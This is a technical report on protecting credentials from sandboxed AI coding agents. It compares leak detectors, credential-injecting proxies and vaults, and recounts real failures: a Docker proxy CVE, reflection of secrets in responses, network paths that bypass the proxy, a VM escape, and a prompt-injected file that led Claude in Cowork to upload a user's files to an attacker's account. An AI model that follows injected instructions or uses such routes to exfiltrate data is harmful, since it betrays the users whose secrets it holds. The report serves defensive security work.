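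A scanner also misses secrets sent through channels it doesn't cover, so one that checks comments won't catch a password that a script sends directly over the network. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* reports that secret scanning, environment filtering and a firewall did not prevent Copilot from disclosing secrets in Comment and Control.

### Activation probes and honeytokens

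*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested three ways to detect a leak that text scanning might miss.

Their activation probe examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, before the model writes anything. The researchers recorded the activations in the model's later layers on 500 harmless prompts. For each new prompt, the probe measures how far each layer's activations are from the usual pattern, and a small neural network turns these distances into a score. The idea is that the activations will show when a model is preparing to reveal a password, whatever form the output takes.

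The researchers used four open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the probe gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.8% of the time. The figure was 73% for searching the output for the secret's exact text. The probe also remained accurate on attacks that asked for encoded secrets, which it had not seen in training.

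In a broader test, Chauhan and Revankar used attacks from four public prompt injection benchmarks and measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Method | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the input | 60% | 15% |
| Sanitizing the output | 55% | 8% |
| Searching the output for honeytokens | 30% | 0% |
| Activation probe | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full system without the probe | 71% | 0.8% |
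| Full system | 94% | 1.8% |

Whether a false alarm rate of 1.5% is low enough depends on how rare attacks are. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the probe would raise about 150 false alarms in those 10,000 prompts and catch the one real attack 88% of the time, so only about one alarm in 170 would be real. A company could still use the probe to trigger a closer check, but stopping the agent at every alarm would be annoying.

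By contrast, honeytokens, which are fake credentials like the canaries in Dragos's test, produce few detections but hardly any false alarms. Chauhan and Revankar placed them in the text the model could see and raised an alarm as soon as one appeared in the output, before anyone could use it. They generated the fakes from statistical models of the characters in real credentials, so that an attacker could not easily tell fake from real.

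If there are *m* real credentials and *k* honeytokens, and the attacker picks one at random, the chance of detection is

*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

where *β* is the chance that the detector misses a leaked honeytoken. With one real password, nine fakes and a miss rate of 1%, the result is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. But an attacker who can tell which password is real will avoid the fakes, and the chance of detection falls to zero. This is a serious problem for a coding agent, because the program it works on usually shows which password it uses. A honeytoken also does nothing to protect the real password if the attacker takes that one first.

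The third method counts leakage across a whole conversation, to catch an attacker who extracts a password slowly. A trained model estimates how many bits of information about the secret each answer reveals, and the system adds up the estimates and blocks the answer once the total reaches a limit. The estimate for one answer cannot exceed about 4.1 bits, so with the researchers' limit of 10 bits, the system cannot block anything before the third answer, even if the agent reveals the whole password in the first.

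Chauhan and Revankar tested this method on only 50 synthetic conversations that they made themselves. Each had 20 turns and contained four to eight attempts to extract part of a secret. The system detected 90% of the attacks and blocked no harmless conversations, while a conventional safety classifier that judged each turn separately detected 12%. Because there were so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the system's detection rate is wide, from about 78% to 97%. The attacks it missed came early in conversations that ended before the total reached the limit.

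These results are promising, but they do not transfer easily to the billing agent. A customer of a closed model cannot see its activations, so only the provider could run the probe. The researchers also did not monitor the arguments of tool calls, which they call a severe blind spot. A coding agent does most of its work through tool calls and could use one to send a password to an attacker.

### When a secret can stay inside

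A developer can prevent disclosure by leaving a file out of the sandbox, having the operating system block every route to it, scrubbing a variable, or removing a secret after setup. These measures make the secret unavailable to the agent's code, so they cannot protect a credential that the code needs while it runs. Scanners, probes and honeytokens can detect some leaks of such a credential, but they can stop a leak only if they recognize it before the data leaves.

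Leaving a credential inside the sandbox is therefore defensible mainly when a thief would gain little from it. OpenAI's guide to sandbox security gives an example. The executor, a program that connects the sandbox to OpenAI's service, needs a key that the agent's code can read. This key can only connect environments. The application's main key, which can start sessions and run models, stays outside. A thief might still use the executor's key to connect their own machine, so OpenAI advises developers to replace or revoke keys when necessary.

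The developer has to judge correctly how little the credential allows. The shared package login in OpenAI's sandboxes, for example, allowed more than its purpose required.

For the billing task, the developer could keep a password in the sandbox for a test database of invented invoices. A thief would gain almost nothing from it. But test versions aren't always practical. *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) notes that imitating an outside service takes a lot of time and may miss unusual cases, and the billing fault could easily be one of them. If the agent can only find the fault in the real invoices, the developer needs a way to let it query the real database without giving it the password.

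## Brokered access: attaching the credential outside the sandbox

The billing agent could query the invoice database through a broker, a trusted program outside the sandbox that holds the real credential and uses it on the agent's behalf. ZenML's *Credential Proxy* describes how the process that runs the agent's commands sends the request and a separate program attaches the token in transit.

### Earlier brokers

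Programmers used brokers long before AI agents existed. Plan 9, an operating system from Bell Labs, has had one called factotum since the early 2000s. Factotum holds a user's keys and implements the protocols that servers use to check them. To log in, a mail program relays messages between the server and factotum until the server accepts. The mail program never has the key and doesn't need its own authentication code.

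The ssh-agent program does this for SSH, the protocol programmers use to log in to servers. It keeps private keys in memory and signs messages at other programs' request. The forwarded SSH sockets described earlier connect to a program like this. Cloud providers' key management services work similarly over a network. An application sends data for the service to sign or decrypt, and the key stays in the provider's hardware. An administrator can let an application use a key without letting it export the key.

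These brokers can safely return their results to the program that asked, because a signature made for one login is of little use for another. A program using a bearer token has to send the token itself to the service, so a broker that returned it to the sandbox would expose the credential. The broker has to add the token between the sandbox and the service, so most brokers for agents are proxies that inject credentials into web requests.

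### One request from start to finish

Suppose the billing agent runs a script that asks GitHub for the open bug reports in the billing repository. The request uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol, and passes through these steps:

1. **The script builds the request.** It reads the environment variable GITHUB_TOKEN and puts the value in the request's Authorization header, a line that tells the service who is asking. The variable contains only a placeholder. According to OpenAI, whose hosted sandboxes work this way, a script that prints the variable gets the placeholder too.

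2. **The request goes to the proxy.** Environment variables tell programs to use the proxy, but some programs ignore them, including the standard fetch function in Node.js, according to Anthropic. The network therefore has to block every other route. Pluto Security (2026), a security company that examined Anthropic's Managed Agents from the inside in April, removed the variables and tried to connect directly. The sandbox could not look up the addresses of outside sites, and connections to known addresses timed out.

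3. **The proxy decrypts the request.** A proxy normally sees HTTPS traffic only as an encrypted stream, which it cannot change. To read the header, it has to pose as GitHub. Programs recognize a website by its certificate, which a certificate authority has signed, and they accept only authorities on a list of trusted ones. The developer adds a private authority to the sandbox's list, and the proxy uses it to issue its own certificate for GitHub's address.

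4. **The proxy looks for a matching rule.** A rule names the hosts that may receive a credential. OpenAI keeps this list separate from the egress allowlist, so a developer can let the sandbox download packages from a site without letting the proxy send the GitHub token there.

5. **The proxy attaches the credential.** It replaces the placeholder with the real token or writes a new header.

6. **The proxy connects to GitHub.** It opens a second encrypted connection and has to check GitHub's real certificate itself. The script cannot do this, because it sees only the proxy's certificate. If the proxy skipped the check, it might give the token to an impostor.

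7. **The proxy returns the response.** It decrypts GitHub's answer, encrypts it again for the sandbox and passes it on.

The two ends of the exchange therefore see different requests:

| | As the sandbox sends it | As GitHub receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | List the open issues in the billing repository | The same |
| Authorization header | "Bearer", then the placeholder | "Bearer", then the real token |
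| Encrypted connection | To the proxy, with a certificate from the private authority | From the proxy, with GitHub's own certificate |

GitHub handles the request like any other made with that token. Its records show which token was used but not which agent session the request came from, so a company that wants to identify the session has to keep the proxy's logs.

Because the proxy decrypts traffic, whoever runs it can read everything the sandbox sends through it. Anthropic runs the proxy in Managed Agents, and Pluto Security points out that Anthropic can read any token a developer has written directly into a request.

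The service's response can also expose the real token to the sandbox, because some services repeat the request's headers in their error messages. *Manage credentials*, the documentation for Docker's agent sandboxes, describes a filter for this. When the proxy has inserted a custom secret (one a developer has registered for a particular site), it searches the response for that secret in its original form and three common encodings, and masks any match. It also blocks partial responses, which might contain only a piece of the secret. Docker does not promise that the filter catches everything, since a service could, for example, split the secret across several fields.

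### Five ways to attach a credential

Products differ in what they leave in the sandbox and how the broker chooses the credential. Many of them combine several of these methods.

| Method | What the sandbox has | What the broker does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder replacement | A dummy value | Swaps it for the credential in requests to listed hosts | Docker's custom secrets, Managed Agents |
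| Silent header insertion | Nothing, or a fixed word | Writes the header on matching requests | Docker's built-in services |
| Model-API proxy | The proxy's address | Adds the model API key | GitHub Agentic Workflows |
| MCP gateway | A list of tools | Passes each tool call to a server that has the credential | GitHub Agentic Workflows, Docker |
| Vault looked up by session | A session that the developer has linked to a vault | Finds the right user's credential and adds it | Managed Agents |

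#### Placeholders and silent insertion

For services that Docker's software already supports, such as GitHub and the main model providers, the proxy overwrites the authentication header whatever it contains. The environment variable is set to "proxy-managed" because some programs won't start if it is empty. For other services, a developer can register a custom secret. Docker then generates a random placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the secret only in particular headers of requests to particular hosts.

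Silent insertion requires less of the program in the sandbox, but the program cannot select between credentials. With placeholders, a developer could in principle provide separate read and write tokens for the same host, and a script would select one by sending its placeholder. This helps prevent mistakes but does not stop an attacker, because any script can usually read both placeholders.

A proxy that searches the header for a placeholder's plain text will not find it when Git logs in over HTTPS, because Git combines the username and password and encodes them in Base64. The proxy has to decode the header first or write a new one. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes a proxy for Google's Gemini agents that intercepts requests to GitHub's main site and its API. The agent sets a dummy token so that GitHub's command-line program will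 run, and the proxy replaces that token in the Authorization header.

Developers also have to decide which parts of a request the proxy may change. An earlier version of Docker's *Credentials* documentation describes replacing placeholders anywhere in traffic to the chosen site, including the request body, which contains the data being sent. Docker now replaces them only in headers. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a setting that lets developers choose headers, bodies or both, with both as the default. Anthropic describes headers alone as the narrower configuration, because agents often build request bodies from the material they are working on. If a placeholder ended up in the text of a public comment, for example, the proxy could publish the real secret.

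#### A proxy for the model

The model API key is easier to broker than most credentials because the harness usually has a setting for the model's address. A developer can set it to the address of a nearby proxy and have the harness send unencrypted requests there. The proxy adds the key and makes the encrypted connection to the provider. This method doesn't require installing a private certificate authority, but it covers only calls to the model.

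GitHub Agentic Workflows uses such a proxy because the coding agents it supports run their harness and their commands in the same container. GitHub puts the model key in a separate container and configures the agent to send its model traffic there. The proxy also records information about each request and response.

However, the proxy does not check which program in the agent's container is calling. GitHub's *Security Architecture* warns developers not to rely on the proxy to authenticate code already running there. An injected script cannot copy the key, but it may still be able to use the model at the company's expense while the job runs. The billing company can avoid this by running the harness outside the sandbox and giving the agent's scripts no route to the model.

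#### An MCP gateway

With an MCP gateway, the agent asks for an operation by name, such as reading an issue, instead of writing a web request. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the gateway runs in its own trusted container and starts each MCP server in a separate container. The agent's call passes through a firewall to the gateway, which forwards it to the GitHub server. That server has the GitHub token and makes the web request to GitHub.

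The proxy does not have to decrypt anything, since the authenticated connection starts outside the sandbox. The developer can also choose which operations the agent can request. GitHub's documentation gives the example of a server that offers tools for reading issues and searching code, but not for deleting a repository. A prompt-injected agent with only those tools could not request the deletion, even if the token allowed it.

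The gateway is less flexible than a web proxy. A script in the sandbox that calls GitHub's API directly will not work unless someone rewrites it to use the tools, so developers who need existing command-line programs will often prefer injection.

#### A vault for each user

When a company offers an agent to its own customers, many of them may use the same agent, and each request has to carry the right person's credential. In Managed Agents, the developer creates a vault for each user and specifies that user's vault when starting a session. A vault can hold up to 20 credentials.

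When Claude calls an MCP tool, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. According to Anthropic, the proxy uses this token to fetch the credential from the vault and then calls the outside service, so even the harness never handles the credential. The proxy selects the credential by the MCP server's address. If several of the session's vaults have a match, the proxy uses the first, and if none do, it tries to connect without a credential.

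Vaults at first worked only with MCP servers. Anthropic's early developer instructions said that other programs that need a login, such as Amazon's or Stripe's command-line tools, could not run inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* later announced placeholders in environment variables to support these programs.

A central store also makes credentials easier to replace, but products differ in how quickly a change takes effect. Anthropic checks the vault periodically during a session, so a replacement or deletion reaches agents that are already running. OpenAI's sandboxes keep the credential they started with, so a replacement applies only to new sessions. Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault also does not revoke it at the service that issued it. A company that suspects theft should revoke the token at the issuing service, such as GitHub, before updating the vault.

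The vault has to be well protected too. Pluto Security notes that anyone with API access to a Managed Agents workspace can use its vaults. They could not read the GitHub tokens stored there, but they could start a session that uses those tokens. A company's Anthropic API key is therefore about as sensitive as the most powerful credential in any vault it gives access to.

On a single developer's computer, the store is usually the operating system's keychain. If a Linux machine has no keychain, Docker uses a plain file, and any process that can read the file can take the credentials. Docker can also fetch a credential from a password manager when the proxy needs it, so the store contains only a reference. By default, Docker keeps the fetched value for 55 minutes.

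### Can the agent read the repository token?

Anthropic's engineers write that in Managed Agents they use each repository's token to clone the repository while the sandbox starts, and then "wire it into the local git remote". Git can then push and pull code without the agent handling the token.

A remote is the address Git fetches a repository from and uploads changes to. Git can save a token as part of that address, in a settings file that any script in the sandbox can read. If Anthropic's engineers had done this, the model would not need to handle the token in normal use, but an injected script could still take it. An outside reviewer, hi120ki, understood the sentence this way and wrote in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* that the tokens are embedded in the remote. The same review concludes that code in the sandbox cannot reach any credentials, which would be wrong if the remote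 contained a usable token.

The developer instructions that Anthropic distributes with Claude Code, which its *Claude API skill* introduces, are more specific. One part, *Managed Agents*, states that the repository token never enters the container and that code running there cannot read it. Git's requests go through a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token after they leave the sandbox. On this account, "wire" means that the engineers set up the remote to work with the proxy.

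Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, the official guide to this feature, says that the service uses the token for cloning and uploading, but does not say where the token is. It also says that the service rejects SSH addresses for repositories, which is consistent with a proxy that adds a header to web requests. Pluto Security checked environment variables, files and the network, but its report does not mention checking the Git remote.

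Code in the sandbox therefore probably cannot read the token. This conclusion relies on Anthropic's own account, but a developer could easily check it by starting a session with a harmless test token, printing the remote's address and searching the sandbox's files for the token's value. The same check is sensible with any hosted service before giving it a token that matters.

The Git proxy also does not cover the whole billing task. The agent can upload a fix through it but cannot open a pull request, because pull requests are a feature of GitHub, not Git. In Managed Agents, the agent opens the pull request through GitHub's MCP server, using a separate credential stored in the vault. In Docker's sandboxes, the agent can run GitHub's command-line program, and the proxy adds the same GitHub token to those requests.

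### Where injection fits badly

Injection works best when a program sends a fixed secret in a header over HTTPS. Many services work this way, but some important ones do not.

**Signed requests.** Amazon's cloud does not ask clients to send their secret key. The client instead computes a signature

*s* = HMAC(*k*, *m*)

where *m* is a description of the request, *k* is a value derived from the secret key, and HMAC is a function that combines the two into a short code. Amazon repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and accepts the request if the codes match. A client in the sandbox would derive *k* from the placeholder and get the wrong code. The proxy cannot correct this by replacement, because the placeholder does not appear anywhere in the request. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their placeholders do not work for signing. A broker would have to compute the signature itself,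 as ssh-agent does.

Some programs use a long-lived secret only to exchange it for a temporary token, which they then send with each request. Anthropic's proxy inserts the secret into the outgoing request but doesn't hide the returned token, which is readable in the sandbox. Anthropic advises developers to make the exchange themselves and store the resulting token in the vault. Docker's proxy can handle sign-in for several coding agents, and it gives the sandbox a dummy value in place of the token.

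**Databases.** Most databases use their own protocols, which have no web headers. PostgreSQL usually makes the client prove by calculation that it has the password, so a placeholder would fail for the same reason as with signed requests. The developer could run a proxy that uses the database's protocol and logs in for the agent. Another option is a custom tool, which Anthropic's deployment guide suggests for services that need authentication. In the billing task, the tool could take an invoice number, look up the invoice with a password kept outside the sandbox, and return it.

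A custom tool must also be secured. Pluto Security points out that in Managed Agents the tool runs in the developer's own application, where the sandbox's protections do not apply. If the invoice tool accepted any database command, a prompt-injected agent could use it to read every customer's record. The developer should check the tool's inputs as carefully as those of a public website.

An SSH connection has no header in which a proxy could put a token, but it works well with ssh-agent, an older kind of broker. Docker forwards the host's ssh-agent into the sandbox, although its newer sandbox configurations have to request this access explicitly. For Git, an HTTPS address is often simpler because it lets the proxy handle the login.

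**Certificate pinning.** Some programs pin certificates, meaning they accept only a particular certificate or authority for a site. They reject the proxy's certificate even if the rest of the sandbox trusts it. The developer can let such a program connect without decryption, but then the proxy cannot add a credential. Programs that keep their own list of trusted authorities, as many Java and Python programs do, can also reject the proxy's certificate, but the developer can usually fix this by adding the private authority to the list.

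**Keys in web addresses.** Some services expect the key as a query parameter, a named value at the end of a web address. Docker replaces custom secrets only in headers, and Anthropic's settings cover only headers and bodies, so neither is designed for a key in the address. Servers also commonly log requested addresses, which makes an address a poor place for a secret.

Some programs check a key's format when they start and reject it if it looks wrong. A placeholder in the right format passes this check, and Docker lets developers supply their own placeholders.

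In most of these cases, the developer can still keep the credential out of the sandbox by running the whole operation outside it. If the developer instead puts just the hard-to-broker credential in the sandbox and brokers the rest, an attacker can still steal that one.

### The Corvic experiments

Vendors describe how a broker should behave, but published tests are rare. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by the researchers' employer, Corvic AI.

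The vault stores a connector for each outside service. A connector contains the service's address, the credential and the name of the header that carries the credential. The agent's code receives only the connector's identifier, and the vault adds the header to requests to that address.

The researchers ran code in Corvic's sandbox and tried to find the credential or make the vault send it to the wrong place. They ran two experiments, one with a GitHub connector and one with a connector for FRED, a database of economic statistics run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand.

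| What the probes tested | Probes | Met expectations |
|---|---|---|
| The vault ties the credential to the connector's host | 5 | 5 |
| Environment variables contain no credential | 2 | 2 |
| Files and mounted folders contain no credential | 2 | 2 |
| Other sites do not receive the credential | 2 | 2 |
| The calling code cannot observe the credential | 2 | 2 |
| The cloud metadata services are out of reach | 2 | 2 |
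| An authorized call works | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 16 |

As a positive control, the script requested the logged-in user's details from GitHub. The request succeeded even though the script contained no token and set no Authorization header, so the vault must have supplied the credential.

For negative controls, the researchers sent requests to three echo services, websites that return each request exactly as they received it. None of the replies contained the connector's Authorization header or anything that looked like a token. The researchers also called OpenAI's API while the GitHub connector was active, and it returned a missing-authentication error. Positive controls are necessary too, because a vault that never added a credential to any request would pass every test for leaks.

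The search inside the sandbox also found no credentials. None of the 20 environment variables had a suspicious name or a value in a known token format. The process's record of its environment was readable but contained no match, and none of 12 common locations for credential files existed. Requests to Amazon's and Google's metadata services timed out after six seconds.

The FRED connector failed because it was configured to send the key in an Authorization header, but FRED requires it as a query parameter. FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues scored connectors separately on whether they worked and whether they were secure, so this failure does not reduce the total of 16 out of 16. They describe it as a functional failure with a secure outcome, since the vault disclosed nothing.

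However, the failure weakens the FRED experiment as evidence. No authenticated call succeeded, so the experiment cannot show that the vault would have kept a working credential away from the echo services. The researchers also searched partly for the prefixes that many providers put on their tokens, and a prefix search could miss FRED's keys, which are plain strings of 32 letters and digits. The GitHub experiment, which used two of the three echo services, provides stronger evidence.

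Kenney and colleagues then estimated how much a vault reduces eight threats. They rated each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two, for a maximum score of 25.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| The credential goes to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Code finds a credential in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
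| A connector has more access than it needs | 20 | 15 |
| A thief reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Logs or error messages reveal a credential | 16 | 8 |
| Someone configures a connector wrongly | 9 | 6 |

The researchers based these scores on judgment, not on the experiments. Neither experiment included a prompt injection, for example, so no measurement supports the fall from 25 to 12. The pattern still makes sense. The scores fall most for threats in which someone exposes or copies the credential. The highest remaining score is for a connector with too much access, because a token that can delete a repository can still delete it when the vault sends the request. Indirect prompt injection has the next highest score, since a vault does not prevent misuse.

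The experiments are a useful check that the vault worked as its makers intended, but the makers reported the results themselves and ran the tests on a single day. The experiments do not measure how often the vault would fail. The researchers did not repeat the probes to measure variation, run many sessions at once or attack the vault itself. They also did not test what happens when an approved site redirects a request to another site, or when an attacker controls the approved site. They suggest running an established prompt injection benchmark against an agent that uses the vault, which would replace their estimate of the remaining risk with a measurement.

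## How brokered access fails

The case for a broker rests on one claim: nobody can steal a credential from a sandbox that the credential never enters. This is true almost by definition, but developers want something stronger. They want an attacker who controls the sandbox to have no way of getting the credential at all, and that requires four conditions:

- The broker is sound, so it sends the credential only where its owner intended.
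- The service does not return the credential in its response.
- Every route out of the sandbox passes through the broker.
- Code in the sandbox cannot reach the place where the broker keeps its credentials.

### A key sent to the wrong host

In November 2026, Peyton Kennedy disclosed a flaw in Docker's agent sandboxes that broke the first condition. The flaw, described in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, involved third-party kits, which are packaged agent configurations. A kit can use one of the developer's stored credentials, such as an Anthropic API key, once the developer approves it.

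According to Docker's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), Docker's software recorded which hosts the developer had approved, but its proxy did not enforce that record when it inserted a credential for a third-party kit. An attacker could publish a harmless kit, wait for developers to approve it, and then release an update that named a different host. The next time a developer started the kit, the proxy would send the real key to the attacker.

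The flaw let the proxy send the key straight to the attacker's server, without the key ever entering the sandbox, so the leak happened even though Docker had kept its promise to developers that their keys would stay out of the sandbox.

The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic, according to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026). Its severity score is only 5.6 out of 10, probably because the developer has to approve the service and later run the modified kit. That requirement isn't very hard to meet, since people who use a kit tend to install its updates.

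Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on November 30. Developers who ran third-party kits on version 0.43.0 or later should update and review their approvals. Docker's logs did not show whether the proxy had inserted a key, so developers cannot use them to rule out a theft. The provider's usage records are a better place to check for one.

### Reflection

Reflection means that a service repeats a credential from the request in its response. Suppose the billing program uses a payment service with a diagnostic page that returns the headers of every request it receives. If the agent's script requests that page through the broker, the script can read the real key in the response.

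Few services reflect a secret back in their responses. Varlock's *Credential proxy*, the documentation for a tool that manages programs' secrets, mentions debugging pages and some error pages as exceptions. Varlock's developers advise assuming that an agent can recover a secret from any host that reflects it.

The main remedy is to bind each secret to hosts that its owner trusts not to return it. In the Corvic experiments, binding kept the GitHub token away from echo services because they were not on the connector's list of approved hosts. Binding does not protect the secret if an approved host echoes the requests it receives.

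fnox's *Credential proxy* describes a tool whose rules can specify the type of request and the part of the site as well as the host. If a rule permits the repository token only in requests about the company's own repositories, the proxy will not send it to a diagnostic page elsewhere on the same host.

A broker can send a secret to an attacker if its host rules are too broad. fnox accepts patterns that cover all the subdomains at one level of a domain, and it sends the real secret to any matching host. Many hosting services let anyone register a subdomain, so such a pattern could match an attacker's site. fnox's developers recommend these patterns only for domains that the user controls or fully trusts.

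The second remedy is to scrub secrets from responses, as Docker's filter and Varlock do. Varlock looks for exact matches in uncompressed text of up to 2 MB. It misses a secret that the service has shortened or encoded differently, and its developers acknowledge that an agent can always obtain a response that the proxy will not scan. They describe scrubbing as an extra layer of defense rather than a boundary.

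Some of these gaps come from a conflict between safety and compatibility. Docker blocks partial responses, which is safer but can break downloads that arrive in pieces. Varlock lets partial responses through unchanged, because altering a piece would stop the program from reassembling the file.

Scrubbing also works only for secrets that the proxy can recognize. If the agent's access lets it create a new token, the service returns a value that the proxy has no record of. Blocking the request for a new token is more reliable than searching the response.

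### Routes around the broker

A program that bypasses the broker does not get the credential. When fnox's developers removed a program's proxy settings and let it connect directly, the service received the useless placeholder.

Direct routes are still dangerous because they can carry other data out of the sandbox, such as the invoices in the billing task. They can also lead to a service that issues credentials, such as a cloud provider's metadata service.

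In Anthropic's Managed Agents, the environment settings direct programs to bypass the proxy when contacting the metadata service. When Pluto Security tried this in April 2026, the request left the container but got no response, because a separate network filter dropped all traffic to private addresses. The proxy alone would not have stopped the request. fnox refuses to connect to private addresses unless the user allows them. It also checks the address each hostname resolves to, so an attacker cannot disguise an internal service as an external one.

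The tools differ in what they do with hosts that have no rule. fnox refuses the connection by default. Varlock allows it but doesn't insert any secrets, which causes fewer problems for ordinary programs. This default protects an API key, but a developer who also wants to keep customer records from leaving the sandbox has to turn on Varlock's strict mode.

Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* points out that hostile code does not need to escape its virtual machine if the designers have overlooked a single network path. Its examples include an empty allowlist that the software treats as permission to connect anywhere, and a DNS service that still works in an otherwise disconnected sandbox.

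Vercel's own product also had an overlooked path. In October 2026, the security startup AIR found that a server approved for Vercel Sandbox could pass data to an unapproved server, according to *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026). AIR said Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, but could not rule it out.

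### An allowed domain and an attacker's key

Data can also leave through the broker itself, in a request that follows all its rules. Someone outside Anthropic reported such a leak in Cowork, whose virtual machine can see a folder the user has chosen. Cowork's proxy lets requests through to Anthropic's API, because the product cannot work without it. Anthropic describes the leak as follows:

1. The user's folder contains a malicious file with hidden instructions and an API key that belongs to the attacker.
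2. Claude reads the file, follows the instructions and opens other files in the folder.
3. Claude calls the Files API, the part of Anthropic's API that stores files, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy checks the destination, finds Anthropic's domain on the allowlist and lets the request through.
5. Anthropic's servers store the files in the attacker's account, where the attacker can download them.

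Keeping the user's own credentials in the host's keychain made no difference, because the attacker had supplied a key. If the folder had contained a .env file, the attacker could have received the passwords in it along with everything else.

Anthropic's engineers fixed this with a second proxy, which intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and accepts only those that carry the session's own token. It therefore rejects an attacker's valid key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from another address.

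This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell a Cowork request from any other customer's request. But code that took full control of the virtual machine would have a better chance of interfering with a proxy there than with one outside.

The engineers had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. They now prefer to think of an entry as a "capability grant", because it gives the agent access to every function available at that domain. For the billing task, the difference might look like this:

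| Allowed service | Why the agent needs it | What an attacker with their own account could also use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | To call the model | Receiving uploaded files |
| GitHub | To clone the code and propose a fix | Receiving data in a repository they own |
| A package registry | To download software | Receiving data in a package published under their name |

If an attacker puts their own key in the authentication header, a proxy that overwrites the header, as Docker's does for its built-in services, keeps that key from reaching the service. A proxy that only replaces placeholders would leave the attacker's key in place. Overwriting is therefore safer against this attack, but the request then carries the company's token and can do whatever that token allows.

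A developer who wants to allow downloads from a domain but block uploads to it needs a proxy that inspects the content of requests. A later section covers these proxies.

### Hosts that the user did not configure

Judging what an allowlist permits is harder if some of its entries are missing from the configuration. In April 2026, when Managed Agents was in public beta, Pluto Security set up an environment that could contact only GitHub's API. Inside the sandbox, the researchers found the token that identifies the container to Anthropic's proxy, and decoded it. It listed GitHub's API and six other hosts:

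| Host | Likely purpose, according to Pluto Security |
|---|---|
| api.anthropic.com | Calls to Anthropic's API |
| api-staging.anthropic.com | A test version of the API |
| artifactory.infra.ant.dev | Anthropic's internal store of software packages |
| sentry.io | Error reports |
| statsig.com | Switching product features on and off |
| statsig.anthropic.com | The same |

Anthropic's service left these hosts out of the configuration it returned to the user. Pluto Security accepts that the platform needs some of them, but says companies need the real list to document where their data can go.

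These additions matter if an allowlist entry allows access to every function at a domain. Files could leave Cowork through the first host in the table, and the fix for that leak does not protect Managed Agents because it runs inside Cowork's virtual machine. Sentry and Statsig serve many other companies, and an attacker might have an account with either. Pluto Security did not report a leak through any of the six hosts, but any process in the sandbox could read the list, and an attacker could use it to choose which hosts to try.

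Pluto Security reported its findings to Anthropic, and the list may have changed since the beta. A developer can check by starting a session with a restricted network and decoding the same token.

### A broker under the agent's own user account

The fourth condition, that the sandbox cannot reach the broker's store, often fails on a developer's own computer. Varlock and fnox normally run there under the developer's user account. If the agent also runs under that account, without a sandbox, the operating system gives it the same rights as the broker. fnox's developers say that such an agent can read the tool's configuration or run fnox to get the secret. The proxy's password keeps out only other users of the machine, because the agent can read the password.

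Both tools have some internal protections. For example, fnox prevents other programs from reading its memory, and Varlock does not reload its rules at the agent's request, so the agent cannot approve its own changes. Varlock's developers acknowledge that these measures make an attack more difficult but are not a hard boundary.

A broker of this kind is still useful against accidents. If an agent prints its environment variables while debugging, it sends only placeholders to the model's provider. The broker offers little protection against an attacker who can make the agent search for credentials.

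The solution is to put the agent in a sandbox and leave the broker outside. fnox's developers list three things that the sandbox has to do:

- keep the stored credentials out of reach, along with the fnox program itself
- block direct network access
- leave a route to the proxy

fnox has an optional sandbox that does this. It hides fnox's own files and the folders where common tools keep their logins, but the rest of the home folder stays readable, so a password in an unusual place is still exposed. On a Mac, the agent can also still contact the system's keychain. If the sandbox cannot start, fnox stops before it loads any secrets. This is safer than Claude Code's default of continuing without the sandbox.

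Even a virtual machine may not protect the credential store if the broker runs on the same host as the sandbox. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw that Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found in Linux's networking code. The flaw let code inside one of Vercel's live sandboxes read the host's memory, about 32 bytes at a time. On test machines set up like Vercel's, Yibelo could also take control of the host.

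Vercel said no report showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets, and nobody is known to have used the flaw in an attack. But brokers usually keep credentials in memory while they work, so a sandbox could have read the keys of any broker running on an affected host. Running the broker on a separate machine avoids this risk but means maintaining another machine.

### Many keys in one place

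A broker has to hold the credentials it keeps from everyone else. If a company uses one broker for all its agents, an attacker who takes over that broker gets every credential it holds.

LiteLLM, a widely used program of this type, is a model gateway. It gives a company's programs a single address for models from many providers and holds the keys for each provider. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* calls it one of the few options for brokering access to models at scale and reports 95 million downloads in a month.

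On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the Python package registry. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions contained code that searched for environment variables, login keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent what it found to a domain resembling LiteLLM's own.

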